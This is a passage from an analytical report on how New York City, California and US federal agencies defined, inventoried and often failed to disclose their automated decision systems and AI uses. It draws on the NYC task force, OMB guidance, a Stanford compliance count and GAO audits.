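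In 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers tried to find out what the task force itself had seen. In *NYC ADS Task Force briefing documents* (Feathers, 2021), he requested the briefing materials that twelve agencies and offices had supplied to it, including presentations, prepared remarks and lists of systems in use. The twelve included all four departments whose examples the members had reviewed. He sent the request to the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, whose director had co-chaired the task force (NYC ADS Task Force, 2019). He did not ask for source code or personal data.

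The Mayor's Office took on the request and estimated that it would reply by 15 October 2021. It then extended the deadline 17 times, always citing the volume of requests, and the last date it gave was 8 May 2024. In September 2025 MuckRock still listed the request as awaiting a response and showed no files. Nothing in the correspondence suggests that the city ever refused the request or released any pages, though a closing letter could have been lost.

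Those papers might explain a discrepancy in the city's accounts. One of the four examples came from the Department of Transportation, but New York City's first official list of algorithmic tools, for 2020, includes none from that department. The department may have stopped using the tool, or the list's definition may have excluded it.

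## Which systems had to be reported: definitions, exemptions and suppliers

Local Law 49's definition of an automated decision system may cover a spreadsheet formula that adds up a column of figures, if a clerk acts on the total. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force gave this example in its final report. The law's wording does not distinguish such a formula from a machine-learning model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse.

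To count as an *agency* system under the law, software must also help with decisions about rules, policies or actions that affect the public. This condition excludes a spreadsheet that tracks the office coffee fund, but not one in which an analyst totals the demand for shelter beds before anybody decides where to open a shelter.

### The dispute over the definition

By April 2019 the members had met about 20 times without agreeing on a definition. They kept finding that the wording covered tools ranging from machine-learning models to calculators.

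Advocates had proposed a definition to the task force in a letter of August 2018, which the AI Now Institute reprinted in its compilation. It covered any software, system or process that "aims to aid or replace human decision making". The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), Cahn's organisation, later complained that the task force was still struggling even though experts had given it a definition. The complaint is a little unfair, because the advocates' wording is no narrower than the law's, and a "process" need not even involve a computer.

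The letter proposed a way to make a broad definition workable. Each agency would keep a public archive of the systems the rules covered and of the systems, or categories of system, it had excluded, with its reasons. Members of the public could challenge an exclusion. The letter gave short-lived Excel formulas as an example of a category an agency might exclude. By December 2019 the coalition had narrowed this exclusion. In the shadow report, Richardson and the other contributors allowed it only for formulas that do not inform significant policy decisions.

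Some task force members wanted to keep the definition broad because any limit might exclude a tool that deserved a closer look. Others thought that covering so many tools would distract the city from the ones the law was meant for, and that nobody could carry out recommendations that applied to all of them. MuckRock quotes Whittaker, who favored the broad definition, disputing the suggestion that it had been the obstacle to the task force's work.

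Both camps had a point, but the harm from a broad definition is easier to see. If the definition covered spreadsheets, a department of 5,000 people with ten each would have to report 50,000 entries to the city, and everyone would notice. A narrow definition could leave out a system without anyone ever noticing. An overseer who cannot check what departments report should probably worry more about a narrow definition, because excess entries can be sorted later.

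### The checklist of May 2019

At the second public forum, on 30 May 2019, the chairs of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force announced that they had posted a checklist for deciding which tools counted as automated decision systems. The *Checklist for Determining whether a Tool or System is an ADS/Agency ADS* has two groups of yes-or-no questions. An official first considers whether the tool is an algorithm, runs on a computer, and makes or helps to make a decision. If all three answers are yes, the tool is an automated decision system. The official then considers whether the decisions concern the city's rules, policies or actions and whether they affect the public, and a "no" to any question in either group excludes the tool.

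The drafters also explained terms that the law had left unexplained. Their examples of decisions include granting a permission, setting the amount of a benefit, choosing whom to investigate or arrest, valuing property and auditing a programme. They required an effect on the public to be material, such as an effect on a legal right or on someone's eligibility for a service, although the law has no such qualifier.

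The last lines of the list exclude programs that only calculate for convenience, or that "simply organize information, such as spreadsheets", from the definition of a computerised implementation of an algorithm. The exclusion is sensible but comes too late. Whether a tool is a computerised implementation is one of the first group of questions, so an official who works through the list in order will pass a spreadsheet there and learn only at the bottom of the final page that it should have failed. The exclusion may also cover more than it appears to, since a database that sorts families by the number of past complaints against them arguably only organises information.

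The explanation of "decision" contains a more serious mistake. It describes a decision as a determination by a city official or employee, which, read literally, excludes any determination that software makes alone. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since the question mentions tools that make decisions, but a cautious agency lawyer could have relied on the wording to leave a fully automatic system unreported.

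The checklist did not end the dispute. Richardson reports that members disagreed about its content in front of the audience at the same forum. In its final report six months later, the task force still described the spreadsheet as an unresolved problem and did not mention the checklist lines that had excluded it.

### Ranking in place of a definition

After failing to agree on another definition, the members turned to the first of the law's six subjects, the criteria for which systems the procedures should apply to. They proposed keeping the definition and ranking the systems it covered. The report's diagram shows this as nested regions, with all the city's computerised systems on the outside, then automated decision systems too minor to manage, then those of low, medium and high priority. The line where automated decision systems begin is dotted because nobody could say exactly where it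 belonged.

Ranking the tools is reasonable, since a city that cannot examine everything should start with those that can take away people's liberty or income. But the considerations for the ranking include the savings a tool produces and the urgency of the need for it, and the task force did not explain whether these should raise or lower a tool's priority. A tool that saves a lot of money might deserve more scrutiny, because the agency has a motive to overlook its faults, or less, because delay would be expensive.

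The larger weakness is that agencies were to rank their own tools. The task force wanted "quality assurance opportunities" to ensure that agencies identified the right ones, but a central office can correct a ranking only if it sees the low-ranked tools too. Otherwise an agency can in effect omit a tool by ranking it too low, just as it could under a narrow definition.

### Local Law 35's three tests

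The reporting bill that Koo introduced in November 2019 became Local Law 35, whose text is in AGORA's *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The Council dropped the term "automated decision system" and defined an "algorithmic tool" instead. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation divides the definition into three tests for the agencies that have to apply it:

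- **Data analysis.** The tool uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method.
- **Decision-making.** It makes decisions about policies and how to implement them, or assists in making them.
- **Public impact.** Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

A tool has to pass all three tests. The data-analysis test does the most to address the problem the task force could not solve, because it covers how a tool was developed as well as how people use it. The Council also excluded calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets, electronic communications and other named items, along with tools that concern only internal management, such as ordering office supplies.

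The exclusions are still ambiguous because the list ends with the words "and does not materially affect" the public's rights and interests. If those words apply to the whole list, a spreadsheet that affects people's rights is not excluded. If they apply only to internal-management tools, every spreadsheet is excluded. The law also covers only tools that an agency used at least once in the previous calendar year, so a tool still in development does not appear until after it has begun to affect people.

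### The federal use case

Federal agencies list uses of AI rather than tools. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Agencies have to list uses regardless of their impact on the public, including entirely internal ones. They also have to include uses that are in development, in pilot or recently retired, and AI that a supplier has embedded in another product. An agency in doubt should "err on the side of inclusion".

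Because ordinary office software now includes AI, that rule alone would produce the flood of trivial entries that some members of New York's task force had feared. OMB judged it impracticable to require a separate entry for every commercial product, but the statute did not allow agencies to leave such products out. OMB therefore listed 20 common uses that an agency can certify together on one form. They include transcribing meetings, drafting documents, summarising long reports, generating code, sorting email, booking travel and unlocking a phone with the owner's face. A use that occurs in many offices needs reporting only once.

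Agencies must still give each high-impact use a separate entry. OMB's 2025 rules define a use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An official might use the same commercial assistant to summarise a trade report and a disability claimant's medical file. Summarising the trade report belongs on the consolidated list, but summarising the medical file may be high-impact if the official relies on the summary to decide the claim. The product and licence are the same in both cases, so the agency can only tell them apart if it knows how officials are using the assistant.

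### Three tools under three rules

The table shows how the rules differ for the child-protection ranking model, a spreadsheet that adds up figures for a city decision, and a general-purpose chatbot that office staff use to draft letters. Local Law 49 never required an inventory, so its column shows only whether each tool falls within the law's definition. The federal column assumes that a federal agency had the same tool.

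| Tool | Local Law 49's definition | Local Law 35 | OMB's 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-protection ranking model | Covered | Listed by the agency | Separate entry |
| Summing spreadsheet | Arguably covered; excluded by the 2019 checklist | Excluded | Not AI, so no entry |
| Office chatbot for drafting | Unclear; depends on whether it helps with decisions | Probably not listed | Consolidated entry |

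Even with the ranking model, which seems the easy case, a reluctant agency could have argued that Local Law 35 did not require a report. The model's score decides only which investigations get an extra quality review, and the Administration for Children's Services classes its purpose as "performance evaluation". Another agency might have called that internal management. Children's Services listed the model, and that was the better reading of the law, because a review can change how investigators treat a family. A federal agency would have had to list the model whatever its effect on the public. But it could have denied that the model was high-impact, and so avoided the extra questions about testing, independent review and appeals that apply to high-impact uses in operation.

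The chatbot is nearly the reverse. It easily passes Local Law 35's data-analysis test, but it probably fails the other two as long as staff use it only to draft letters. Under the federal rules the agency certifies it, but a reader learns only that someone in the agency drafts documents with AI. If a caseworker began asking the chatbot which applicants looked most deserving, Local Law 35 would cover it even though the software had not changed, and the people who compile the inventory might not find out.

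Everyone was glad to exclude spreadsheets, but whether they were right depends on what a spreadsheet contains, as one of California's entries shows.

### California's survey

California's Assembly Bill 302, enacted in 2023, requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems. A system is high-risk if it helps officials make discretionary decisions, or makes them in the officials' place, and those decisions have legal or comparably serious consequences. Among these are decisions with a material effect on people's access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The statute does not cover the University of California, the legislature, the courts or most boards.

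The California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, gave them the definition and sent weekly reminders. In its first annual report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department said that none of the 198 agencies that replied used one. Those agencies included the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation and the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits.

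CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news organisation that covers the state, pointed out that the state was already known to use algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and to flag possibly fraudulent unemployment claims. The fraud software had paused payments to 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said his department did not know which algorithms agencies used and had reported only what they told it, according to Valley Wide Newspaper's version of the story. When the reporter asked whether the corrections and unemployment tools met the definition, he left that judgement to the agencies.

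CalMatters (2026) later requested the data behind the report and received a single spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" for every agency. If the heading is accurate, the agencies denied using any automated decision system, a far stronger claim than the one in the official report. The heading may only have been careless shorthand. Either way, the department had collected only a one-word answer from each agency, without any reasons that others could examine.

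The agencies' reasons can therefore only be inferred. They may have reasoned that a system does not count if a human makes the final decision. This is a poor reading of the definition, which includes tools that merely assist, but the department gave it some encouragement. In the next round, it considered whether staff used a system's output for immediate decisions or as part of a fuller review. Most agencies could describe almost any tool as part of a fuller review.

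The answer changed in the next round. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial, from four agencies. Three of the six belong to the corrections department. One is COMPAS, a commercial assessment based partly on interviews with prisoners, which the department has used for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Another, the California Static Risk Assessment, uses age, sex and criminal history to predict whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People with the top score cannot enter certain community re-entry programmes, and parole agents supervise them as "High Control" cases. It is hard to read the definition of high-risk in a way that excludes this system.

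Part of the third corrections entry is a form that combines scores for a parolee's home, job, supervision level and a few other factors, and recommends either keeping the person on parole or discharging them. One of the inputs is a statistical prediction, but a clerk could probably do the combining step in Excel. A rule that excludes spreadsheets because they are simple would exclude a calculation like this if an agency did it in a spreadsheet.

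KPBS reports that the technology department attributed the longer list to closer questioning, including meetings with agencies. But the department says it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, to clarify and confirm their answers. An agency that had answered "no" could file a supplementary response, but there is no sign that anyone met with it. So the interviews mainly tested the positive answers, and six agencies withdrew their entries after deciding that their systems did not qualify, including the Department of Finance, which had reported an AI tool for analysing bills. These withdrawals may all have been correct, but checking only the agencies that report a system makes "no" the easier answer.

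The agencies also had mixed guidance on whether the six named areas were examples or a complete list. The statute lists them after the word "including", and the department's interview criteria treat them as examples. But elsewhere in the same report, the department says the categories do not include other areas, such as tax. A tax official could reasonably have concluded from this that a tax system did not have to be reported.

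California's inventory doesn't include chatbots, and New York's probably wouldn't either. KPBS notes that the report omits Poppy, an assistant that state employees use to draft documents and research policy, and the state university's contract for a version of ChatGPT. Both may properly fall outside the definition. Under the federal guidance, an agency would have to certify at least the use of an assistant for drafting.

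### Defence, intelligence and policing

Some systems meet the definition but are exempt from reporting. OMB's guidance excludes the whole Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory, including the consolidated form. The Defense Department's exemption covers much more than secret work, since it also leaves out AI the department uses for travel, recruitment or health care. A separate exclusion covers AI in national security systems, roughly those used for intelligence, military command or classified information, whichever agency runs them. That exclusion alone would have protected most of the Defense Department's secrets.

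The other federal agencies send the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a fuller inventory than they publish. For each use, the agency marks whether to withhold it from the public version. It may withhold a use if disclosure would conflict with the law or government policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or a breach of the law, or to avoid embarrassment.

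These rules are good but have a gap. An agency that has waived a risk requirement for a withheld use must still publish the number of uses with waivers and the number of requirements it waived for each, but it does not have to publish how many entries it has withheld altogether. Publishing that total would give away very little, and it would let Congress or a journalist see, for example, if one agency had withheld two entries and another two hundred.

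New York has narrowed the wording of its exemptions. Unlike Local Law 49, Local Law 35 has no exemption for proprietary information as such, and its police exemption covers only disclosures that would interfere with an active investigation. Agencies must also withhold information if disclosing it would break another law or endanger the public.

Policing has been the hardest area to cover. Human Rights Watch (2019) objected that the oversight function the mayor had just created exempted the police department's investigative tools, such as its crime-pattern software Patternizr, although these could seriously affect people's rights. The police do report under Local Law 35, and they listed three tools for 2025. In 2019 the Brennan Center had told the task force that the police used four kinds of automated system: predictive policing, face recognition, social-media monitoring and licence-plate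 readers. The list of three may be complete, because the department may have stopped using a system, or may think that a plate reader only matches numbers and makes no decision. The department may also have withheld a tool. The law does not require an agency to say when it has withheld one, so when any agency reports zero tools, it could have none or none that it can disclose.

### Supplier secrecy

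A contract can keep a system off a list, or leave its entry nearly empty, because the supplier forbids the agency to repeat what it knows or never gave it the information. A legislature or a court can sometimes overcome the legal restriction. Missing information is a harder problem, because a disclosure rule cannot make an agency report what it does not know.

Most members of New York's task force agreed that proprietary restrictions could keep important information from the public, but the group left the subject for others to study and did not identify a contract that had caused the problem. The AI Now Institute told the task force that suppliers obstruct scrutiny with broad proprietary claims, often without evidence that an inspection would hurt them commercially, and that even officials cannot understand many of the new tools they use. These claims came from campaigners who did not attach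 the contracts, so it is hard to know how common the problem is.

In a rare admission for an agency, California's corrections department says in the state's inventory that it uses COMPAS together with its static risk score "to mitigate the risk of relying on a single 'black box' algorithm". It describes the static score as a second opinion. This is not very reassuring, because COMPAS identifies needs such as drug treatment, while the static tool predicts arrests. The two could disagree when both are working properly, and agreement doesn't show that either is right. The department does occasionally commission independent validation studies, which can show whether a tool's scores are accurate without examining its inner workings.

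New York's child-protection model, by contrast, has no supplier because the agency's own staff built it. According to the entry, they trained it on about 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022 and tested it on another 205,000. The agency has shared little information about the model, but it was able to write a description when the city required one.

For systems that agencies bought, Richardson and her contributors proposed that the contract require the supplier to describe the product. The supplier would have to hand over details of the data used to develop and test it, a plain-language account of how it reaches a result, any tests for accuracy or bias, design documents, marketing claims, and plans for updates. With that file, an agency could answer most inventory questions without going back to the company. The marketing claims are useful because an auditor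 can compare them with the test results.

Local Law 35 requires an agency to describe a supplier's involvement, but to name the company only "when feasible" and to give the date it began using the tool only "if known". Federal agencies must name the supplier and describe any data used to train or evaluate the model. For a commercial product, they can report only what the company has chosen to tell them about that data.

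## Federal agencies that published no inventory

In the first round of federal inventories, in 2022, most of the agencies covered by the order that created the inventories appear to have published nothing, although they answer to the president and a president had ordered them to publish. Even a thin entry about a supplier's product lets readers know that the product exists.

### What Executive Order 13960 required

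Donald Trump's Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI, issued in December 2020, required each federal agency to prepare a yearly inventory of its "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, including planned ones (Federal Register, 2020). The order covered AI that an agency built or bought and AI embedded in other systems, but excluded national security systems, research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Joe Biden left the order in force, and in 2025 the Office of Management and Budget still cited it, along with a later statute and memorandum, as a basis for its instructions to agencies.

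The Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agency technology chiefs led by OMB officials, had 60 days to publish a format for the inventories. Agencies then had 180 days to complete them. After finishing, an agency had 60 days to share its inventory with other agencies and 120 days to publish it "to the extent practicable". The council issued its instructions in the autumn of 2021, more than seven months late, which delayed the later deadlines. It told agencies to upload their inventories to an internal government site by 22 March 2022. An agency that finished on that day had until 20 July to publish.

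Each agency also had to check the AI it already used against the order's principles, such as accuracy and respect for civil liberties, and draw up plans to fix or retire any that fell short. An agency without an inventory would have had trouble doing this systematically.

The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and 19 independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also applied only to agencies "that have use cases for AI" within its scope. Read literally, it did not require an agency with no AI to file even a statement that it had none.

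The order set no penalty for failing to comply and assigned nobody to pursue late agencies. Its duties were subject to available funds, and its last clause ruled out any right that a member of the public could enforce in court.

### The Stanford count

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) tried to find every inventory the order should have produced. The three Stanford researchers searched mainly from late October to mid-November 2022, released their findings in a white paper that December, and presented them at a conference in August 2023.

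The researchers could not find an official list of the agencies the order covered, so they made one. They started with 278 agencies in a sourcebook published by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They removed the exempt agencies and several that were defunct or had changed their names, which left 220. Many of these belong to larger departments, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which is in the Department of Transportation.

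The researchers looked for each agency's inventory at the web address the council had recommended, through a Google search, through the search function on the agency's own site, and on AI.gov, where the government collected published inventories. They may have missed a few, but they argued that an inventory that is hard to find does little for the public. That is reasonable, though it means they counted accessible inventories rather than all inventories.

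The sub-agencies were harder to count, because nearly every inventory came from a parent department. The researchers counted a sub-agency as having published if its department's inventory listed at least one of its uses. The Justice Department listed uses by the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Drug Enforcement Administration but none by its other 12 sub-agencies, so the researchers counted the department and those two as having published and the other 12 as not. Some of the 12 may have told the department that they had nothing to list, so the researchers also did the count with every sub-agency merged into its parent.

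The table gives the number of agencies with no inventory in each group.

| Group | Sub-agencies counted separately | Sub-agencies merged into parents |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies probably covered | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| Agencies with more than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Large agencies with known AI uses | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The researchers gave credit for any inventory, whatever its quality, so these figures do not include the gaps that GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found in the published inventories.

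The conference paper's abstract reports that "nearly half of agencies" had failed to publish an inventory, including agencies with demonstrable uses of machine learning. This figure, from the bottom row of the table, is less dramatic than the 76% but much better.

### Silence or nothing to report

The 76% figure may overstate how many agencies failed to comply, because many of the 220 may have had no AI. The list includes the Medicare Board of Trustees, which is unlikely to use machine learning. An agency without AI could publish nothing and still comply with the order. Excluding the smallest agencies helps a little, but an agency with 500 employees might not use AI either.

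The agencies in the bottom row address this objection because there was separate evidence that they used AI. For a 2019 report to the Administrative Conference, a team that included Ho searched for machine learning at the 142 largest agencies and found it in use or under consideration at 64. Removing the agencies exempt from the order left 49, or 23 after merging sub-agencies into their parents. Lawrence and colleagues then checked whether the uses at those 23 were still plausible in 2022.

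Twelve of the 23 had published an inventory and 11 had not, according to the paper's own list. (One sentence in the text gives 11 as the number that had published, which seems to be a slip.) The 11 were:

- the Departments of Education, the Treasury, and Housing and Urban Development;
- the General Services Administration, the Small Business Administration and the National Archives;
- the Postal Service, the Railroad Retirement Board and the Legal Services Corporation;
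- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission.

The Treasury is the clearest case of an agency that published no inventory despite having AI to report. Its Internal Revenue Service used machine learning to detect fraudulent claims for tax refunds and had published a privacy assessment of the system, so the department must have known about it. The General Services Administration also published no inventory, even though it hosted the centre that Congress had set up to help other agencies adopt AI.

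Three of the 11 are doubtful. The 2019 search counted uses that an agency had only considered, and the researchers were unsure whether the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission had any active use in 2022. The Legal Services Corporation is a nonprofit that Congress created to fund legal aid, so the order may not have covered it. Without these three, the count is 8 of 20, or 40%. One of the eight, the housing department, had published a statement that it had no relevant uses, but the researchers did not accept the statement because the 2019 search had found one.

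In August 2023 an OMB spokesperson said that 2023 was the first year small agencies had been required to take part, according to FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*. The order has no exemption for small agencies, but the Stanford figures suggest that they were in practice exempt from the first round. Of the 78 parent agencies in the count, 22 come under the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, which covers the main departments and agencies. Seventeen of those 22 had published an inventory or a statement that they had no uses. Seventeen is also the total for all 78, so it appears that none of the other 56 had published anything. It is unlikely that all 56 independently ignored an instruction, so probably nobody had pressed them to publish.

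If OMB expected inventories only from those 22, then 5 of them, or 23%, failed to publish one. The five were Education, the Treasury, the General Services Administration, the Small Business Administration and the Office of Personnel Management. The 23% rate is the fairest to the agencies because it is based on what OMB seems to have asked for. The rate rises to 48% if every agency known to have AI should have disclosed it, and to 76% if the order required inventories from everyone, as it might have. But whoever was to blame, the lack of a Postal Service inventory meant that the public could not use one to find out in 2022 whether the Postal Service used AI.

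The same spokesperson told FedScoop that an agency that does not use AI must post a statement saying so. An agency that publishes nothing has therefore failed to comply. These statements are useful because researchers can check them. They compared the housing department's statement with the 2019 findings and rejected it, which they could not have done for the Railroad Retirement Board because it published nothing.

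However, the clarification came 17 months after the first deadline, in a reply to a reporter, and the wording of the order suggests the opposite. It also works only if somebody keeps a list of the agencies required to answer. AI.gov listed only the inventories that agencies had published, so visitors could not see which agencies were missing. The site was slow to add inventories, and FedScoop found that those of NASA and the Office of Personnel Management seemed to have been added only on the morning of 16 August 2023.

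### The AI plans due under the 2019 order

Compliance was even worse with an earlier order, Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, on American leadership in AI. It required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for applying OMB's guidance on regulating AI in the private sector. OMB issued the guidance in November 2020, more than a year late, and told agencies to post their plans by 17 May 2021.

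Lawrence and colleagues looked for plans from 41 agencies in November 2022 and found five; the other 88% had posted none. OMB's template asked, among other things, which laws gave the agency power to regulate AI and what AI-related information it collected from the companies it regulated. The Department of Energy answered "none" to every question. The Department of Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development (USAID) reported collecting no such information. The Department of Health and Human Services, which listed 11 statutes and 32 collections of information, was the only one of the 41 agencies whose plan showed the public how it gathered information on AI from industry.

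The 88% figure is less reliable than the 48%. The order had the chairs of a White House committee decide which agencies had to file, but the researchers could not find a list, and a committee member they asked did not answer. They made their own from cabinet-level bodies, the 19 independent regulators and USAID, and admitted that it might be too long or too short. It includes the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and OMB, neither of which has much to do with regulating companies. The researchers also had no outside evidence, like the 2019 search, to show which of the 41 agencies had something to report.

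Even so, some absences are hard to excuse. The Department of Transportation was among the 36, and any sensible list would have included it, since it sets safety rules for aircraft and cars.

### Why agencies did not publish

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and say vague instructions made the problem worse. They worked from public documents, so they inferred the agencies' reasons from results. Reporters later got some answers from the agencies directly.

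The researchers struggled to work out which agencies were covered, and agency lawyers had the same texts. Neither the order nor the council's instructions explained whether a sub-agency should file separately. The order exempted 19 independent regulators, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, yet that agency told FedScoop in August 2023 that it had uploaded an inventory and was working on a public version. It may have been responding to the inventory requirement that Congress had passed in late 2022. According to a separate FedScoop report, the Department of Energy said that clearer guidance on the line between a use case and research had helped it compile a fuller list. Unclear rules could explain why a small board or a sub-agency stayed silent, but not why the Treasury did, since it is clearly a federal agency.

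**No responsible official.** The order gave each agency 30 days to name officials to coordinate the work. More than two and a half years later, in August 2023, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, told FedScoop that it had yet to name one. It had compiled an inventory but was still reviewing it for security and had not published it. This is the only confirmed case, as the researchers could not tell from public sources whether other agencies had met the requirement. They noticed that in the Department of Energy's inventory, each office that reported gave a single contact for all its entries. They suspected that these offices had someone in charge of reporting and that the offices missing from the inventory did not, but an office with nothing to report would also be missing.

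Federal agencies have too few skilled staff and find it hard to hire AI specialists. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. The order required the Office of Personnel Management to report within a year on how staff exchange schemes could bring in more AI expertise, but in mid-2023 the office was still collecting data for the report, according to FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem*.

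But listing the AI an agency uses takes far less expertise than building it. Several agencies asked their divisions what they were using. The Department of Education finished its first inventory in February 2023, two months after the white paper reported it missing. The department may already have been working on it, but an agency that could finish so soon after criticism probably had the staff it needed. A staff shortage seems to explain poor inventories better than missing ones.

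There is more evidence for weak direction from the White House than for the other explanations. The council issued its instructions late, and OMB missed the order's deadline for publishing a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write. Lynne Parker, who had directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office, told FedScoop that the first year's effort "was, frankly, trying to check a box". She said it had concentrated on getting something reported, without much thought about how anyone would use the information. The council's public guidance for 2023 gave no date for submitting inventories. When FedScoop asked about the deadline, the council replied with a short summary of its responsibilities.

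The pattern of publication also fits the idea that OMB's attention mattered. All the agencies that published in 2022 had close ties to OMB, and Lawrence and colleagues noted that nearly all those that published after their white paper did too. These are also the largest agencies, with the most staff and the most AI, so the pattern does not prove that OMB's attention made the difference. But size alone would not explain why none of the other 56 published.

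The timing of the order may also have reduced compliance. Trump issued it after losing an election, and officials may have expected the next president to drop it. Lawrence and colleagues mention this as a possible alternative to their own explanation. It is plausible for 2021, but by the time the inventories were due, a council working under Biden had issued the instructions, so officials had little reason to think the requirement had lapsed.

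Agencies faced no penalty for failing to publish an inventory, and agencies with many duties tend to neglect the ones nobody enforces. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told FedScoop that the public could not easily test what agencies had left out, as it can under the Freedom of Information Act. The lack of a penalty doesn't fully explain the missing inventories, because the 12 large agencies that published faced none either, but it helps explain why the others could stay silent for months after the deadline.

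The president can dismiss the head of nearly every agency on the list, but no president was going to dismiss a Treasury secretary over a missing inventory. Smaller sanctions might have been used, such as a call from OMB or a published list of late agencies, but there is no sign that the White House used them publicly for most of 2022. Outsiders applied some of the pressure instead. Between the white paper's release and the summer of 2023, eight agencies, including the Treasury and the General Services Administration, published an inventory or an explanation. The National Archives announced that it would post its inventory only after FedScoop asked about it. Progress was still slow, and Parker (2023) told a Senate committee that twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their uses by 10 May, nearly two and a half years after the order.

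## Errors and omissions in the published inventories

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that December by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviews the AI inventories of the 23 civilian departments and agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act. GAO left out the Defense Department because it had recently reported on it separately. Twenty of the 23 agencies had filed inventories with OMB, listing a total of 1,241 current and planned uses of AI. Five of the 20 had given complete information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories.

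### The errors GAO found

GAO's auditors compared the inventories with instructions that the Chief Information Officers Council had issued in 2021. For each use, an agency had to give identifying details, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the public could see the entry. Agencies also had to leave out research and development. The auditors ran electronic tests for missing data and duplicates, and questioned agency officials.

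| Error | Agencies | Uses affected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 had no stage of development |
| Stage of development not among the form's options | 9 | 151 |
| Research and development, which the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department, plus some at Homeland Security |
| Duplicates | 4 | At least 8 |

The most serious omission was the stage of development, because without it a reader cannot tell whether a system is in use or only planned. Agencies reported 228 uses in operation and 516 planned. They left the stage blank for another 346, so the number in operation could have been anywhere from 228 to 574, or higher if some of the non-standard answers also meant "in use". The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had entered "FDA approved" as a stage. Its officials told GAO that none of the options described their uses accurately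 and that the form had no "other". Their complaint about the form is fair, but a regulator's approval of a medical product doesn't show whether any hospital uses it.

State Department officials said they had included research projects because they expected the projects to be used eventually. The Agency for International Development attributed the inclusion of its own to a staff oversight. If none of the State Department's 15 non-AI entries were also counted as research projects, nearly a quarter of the 1,241 listed uses should not have been included.

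The five agencies with complete information were the Education and Justice departments, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. Together they had listed only 19 uses. GAO used "comprehensive" to mean that an agency had filled in the required fields for the uses it reported. The Justice Department met this standard with four entries, although the Stanford researchers had noticed that 12 of its 14 sub-agencies were missing from its published inventory.

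### What happened to the recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen of the recommendations were for an agency to correct its inventory, and the rest dealt with other duties, such as OMB's overdue guidance on buying and using AI. Ten agencies agreed with their recommendations.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations by July 2025, and the other 16 had not carried out any. None of the four was about an inventory. The Transportation Department had sent OMB its plan for regulating AI, and the Office of Personnel Management had listed the government's staff exchange programmes and reported on how they could bring in AI expertise. The fourth asked OMB for a public roadmap of its guidance, and GAO closed it because President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained one. President Trump revoked that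 order, including the roadmap, in January 2025, but GAO still counts the recommendation as carried out.

In its 2024 follow-up notes, GAO explained why its inventory recommendations were still open. GAO found gaps in the 2023 inventories that Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. The health and labor departments sent no update. Others, including the Treasury, were waiting for OMB's new instructions, which was reasonable because they would otherwise have had to revise the same list twice. An open recommendation therefore doesn't prove that an agency did nothing. The inventories grew a great deal after 2023, and some of the old errors may have disappeared without GAO recording it.

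### GAO's right of access

GAO could check the inventories because federal law gives it the right to inspect agencies' records. New York's task force could only request information, and it never received a list to check.

The GAO auditors worked from the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB, which included entries the public could not see. Agencies had marked 888 of the uses as releasable. GAO treated the other 353 as not public because the agency had either said so or left the question blank. Blank answers may account for many of these. GAO counted none of the Department of Energy's 117 uses as public, yet Energy had a public inventory in 2022, which the Stanford researchers examined. Energy was also one of the 13 agencies with missing information, so it probably left the question blank rather than choosing to withhold all its uses.

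Officials at OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to meet GAO's auditors during a 2025 review of federal AI requirements, so GAO published its report without those meetings. The science office did send written comments.

### The face recognition system missing from the inventory

GAO tested the entries that agencies had listed, so it could find ones that were incomplete, duplicated or out of place, but not uses that agencies had left out.

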